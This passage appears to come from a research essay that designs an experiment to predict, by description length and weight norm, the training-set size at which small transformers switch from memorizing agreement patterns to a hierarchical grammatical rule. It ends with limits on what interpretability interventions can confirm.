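Nobody has yet carried out all seven steps on any of the tasks in this literature. The agreement task is a good choice, because Ahuja and colleagues have already calculated grammar scores for training sets of 12 and 120 sentence types. A new experiment would involve predicting the results for training sets between those sizes.

The training sets would have 12, 16, 20, 24, 32, 48, 72 and 120 types. Exactly a quarter of the types in each set would contain a center-embedded clause, because Qin and colleagues found that such clauses strongly affect which rule a network learns.

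The candidates would be a context-free grammar and a regular grammar for each rule, plus the flat grammar, which memorizes, and the one-state grammar. This adds the two combinations missing from the original comparison. The list also needs the shortcut of making every verb agree with the first noun. For each training set, the researchers would run the same automatic search for more compact grammars, calculate the totals, and then calculate the probability the best grammar assigns to each verb form in the test sentences. These probabilities would replace the loose interpretation of a one-state win as "no preference".

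The published totals allow a rough guess at the switching point. The context-free grammar beats the regular one at both 12 and 120 types, so the predicted switch is from no preference to the hierarchical rule, not from the linear rule to the hierarchical one. If fit is proportional to the number of types T, the small grammars give

context-free: −169 − 2.8T; one-state: −51 − 10.1T,

and these are equal at about 16 types. The large grammars give −367 − 5.3T and −58 − 19.1T, which are equal at about 22. A straight line between the published totals puts the switch at about 14. The new small sets would contain center-embedded clauses and the compact grammars could change the ranking, so the registered prediction has to come from the full calculation. But the guess explains why half of the training sets have 24 types or fewer.

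Weight norm also predicts a switch from memorizing the sentence types to following a rule, by the same reasoning as for the critical dataset size. To estimate the norms, the researchers would train three groups of extra networks at each size. The first group's data would include a few sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule, and the second group's data would include a few that fit only the linear rule. The third group's data would give each sentence type a randomly chosen verb form, so that the networks had to memorize. The predicted algorithm is the candidate with the smallest norm at a given training loss. These estimates are imperfect because training may not find the smallest weights, and random verb forms may lead the researchers to overestimate the norm needed for memorizing.

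If both measures put the switch between the same two sizes, the experiment can't distinguish between the measures, and the researchers should change the architecture first. Otherwise they register both predictions and train 50 seeds at each size with weak weight decay and another 50 with stronger weight decay, for a total of 800 networks. With the original settings, each network would have six layers and train for 200,000 steps.

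Qin and colleagues count a network as committed to a rule if its test accuracy is above 95% or below 5%, and the same cutoffs would work here, applied to all the verbs in a sentence. The switching point would be the smallest size such that more than half of the seeds produce hierarchical networks at that size and every larger one. Fifty seeds are enough, because if the true share of hierarchical networks is two thirds, 25 or fewer of the 50 will be hierarchical only about 1% of the time.

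Predicting where the networks switch rules is also more informative than predicting which of two rules they learn. The switch could fall in any of the seven gaps between neighboring sizes, or not happen at all. If these eight outcomes are equally likely under a rival explanation, a confident and correct prediction multiplies the odds in favor of the simplicity explanation by eight, whereas choosing correctly between two equally likely rules only doubles them.

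### Results that would count against each measure

| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| The switch comes where the grammars predicted, at both strengths of weight decay | Weight norm |
| The switch comes where the norms predicted, and more networks follow the lowest-norm candidate when weight decay is stronger | Description length |
| The switch comes somewhere else or not at all, or most networks learn a rule that neither measure ranked first | Both |

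This design changes the networks' bias by varying weight decay. This leaves every grammar's score the same, so if it strongly affected which rule the networks learned, that would be a problem for description length as an explanation, even if the networks switched rules at the predicted point. The networks must still fit the training data under the stronger weight decay, or the comparison means little.

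More runs at 48 types could vary the share of center-embedded clauses. If the networks changed rules but neither measure's ranking changed, that would count against both measures and support Qin and colleagues' emphasis on the data.

"Description length" here is a total that counts each sentence type once. According to the published figures, a learner that counted every training sentence would memorize at both 12 and 120 types. The version that counts every sentence should have its own registered prediction, and a switch to the hierarchical rule at any size would be evidence against it. After a failed prediction, a defender of description length could propose another set of grammars, but would need a new task to test them on.

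### What interpretability tools can't settle

The test sentences show which rule a network's answers follow. To check the mechanism behind those answers, researchers could take a random sample of the networks and swap internal activity between sentences. As a network processes "my zebra by the yaks", they would replace its activity at "zebra" with the activity for "zebras". If the network follows the hierarchical rule, its verb should change from "swims" to "swim", while a swap at "yaks" should change nothing. A network using the first-noun shortcut would also pass this check, so the test also needs sentences with verbs inside relative clauses. A swap with no effect would be hard to interpret, because the network may already have copied the information to another position.

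An algorithm that passes such checks may not be the only one that would. Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of candidate algorithms to parts of tiny networks and tested each match by intervening on those parts. Several algorithms passed for the same network, and one algorithm could pass when matched to different parts of it. In the grammar experiment, interventions can therefore reject a candidate more convincingly than they can confirm one.

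Mixtures are even harder, because the searches that found both rules in one transformer depended on test answers. Ahuja and colleagues also ran a search that used only the training data. It removed about 80% of the attention heads and kept accuracy on familiar sentences, but accuracy on the test questions fell from 30% to 23%. The remaining heads still didn't follow either rule consistently.

No current tool can measure the description length of a network's algorithm in the same units as a grammar's, or prove that a circuit uses the smallest possible weights for its algorithm. The experiment can therefore test whether a measure predicts the networks' behavior, but it can't confirm that the networks contain the grammars used to make the prediction.
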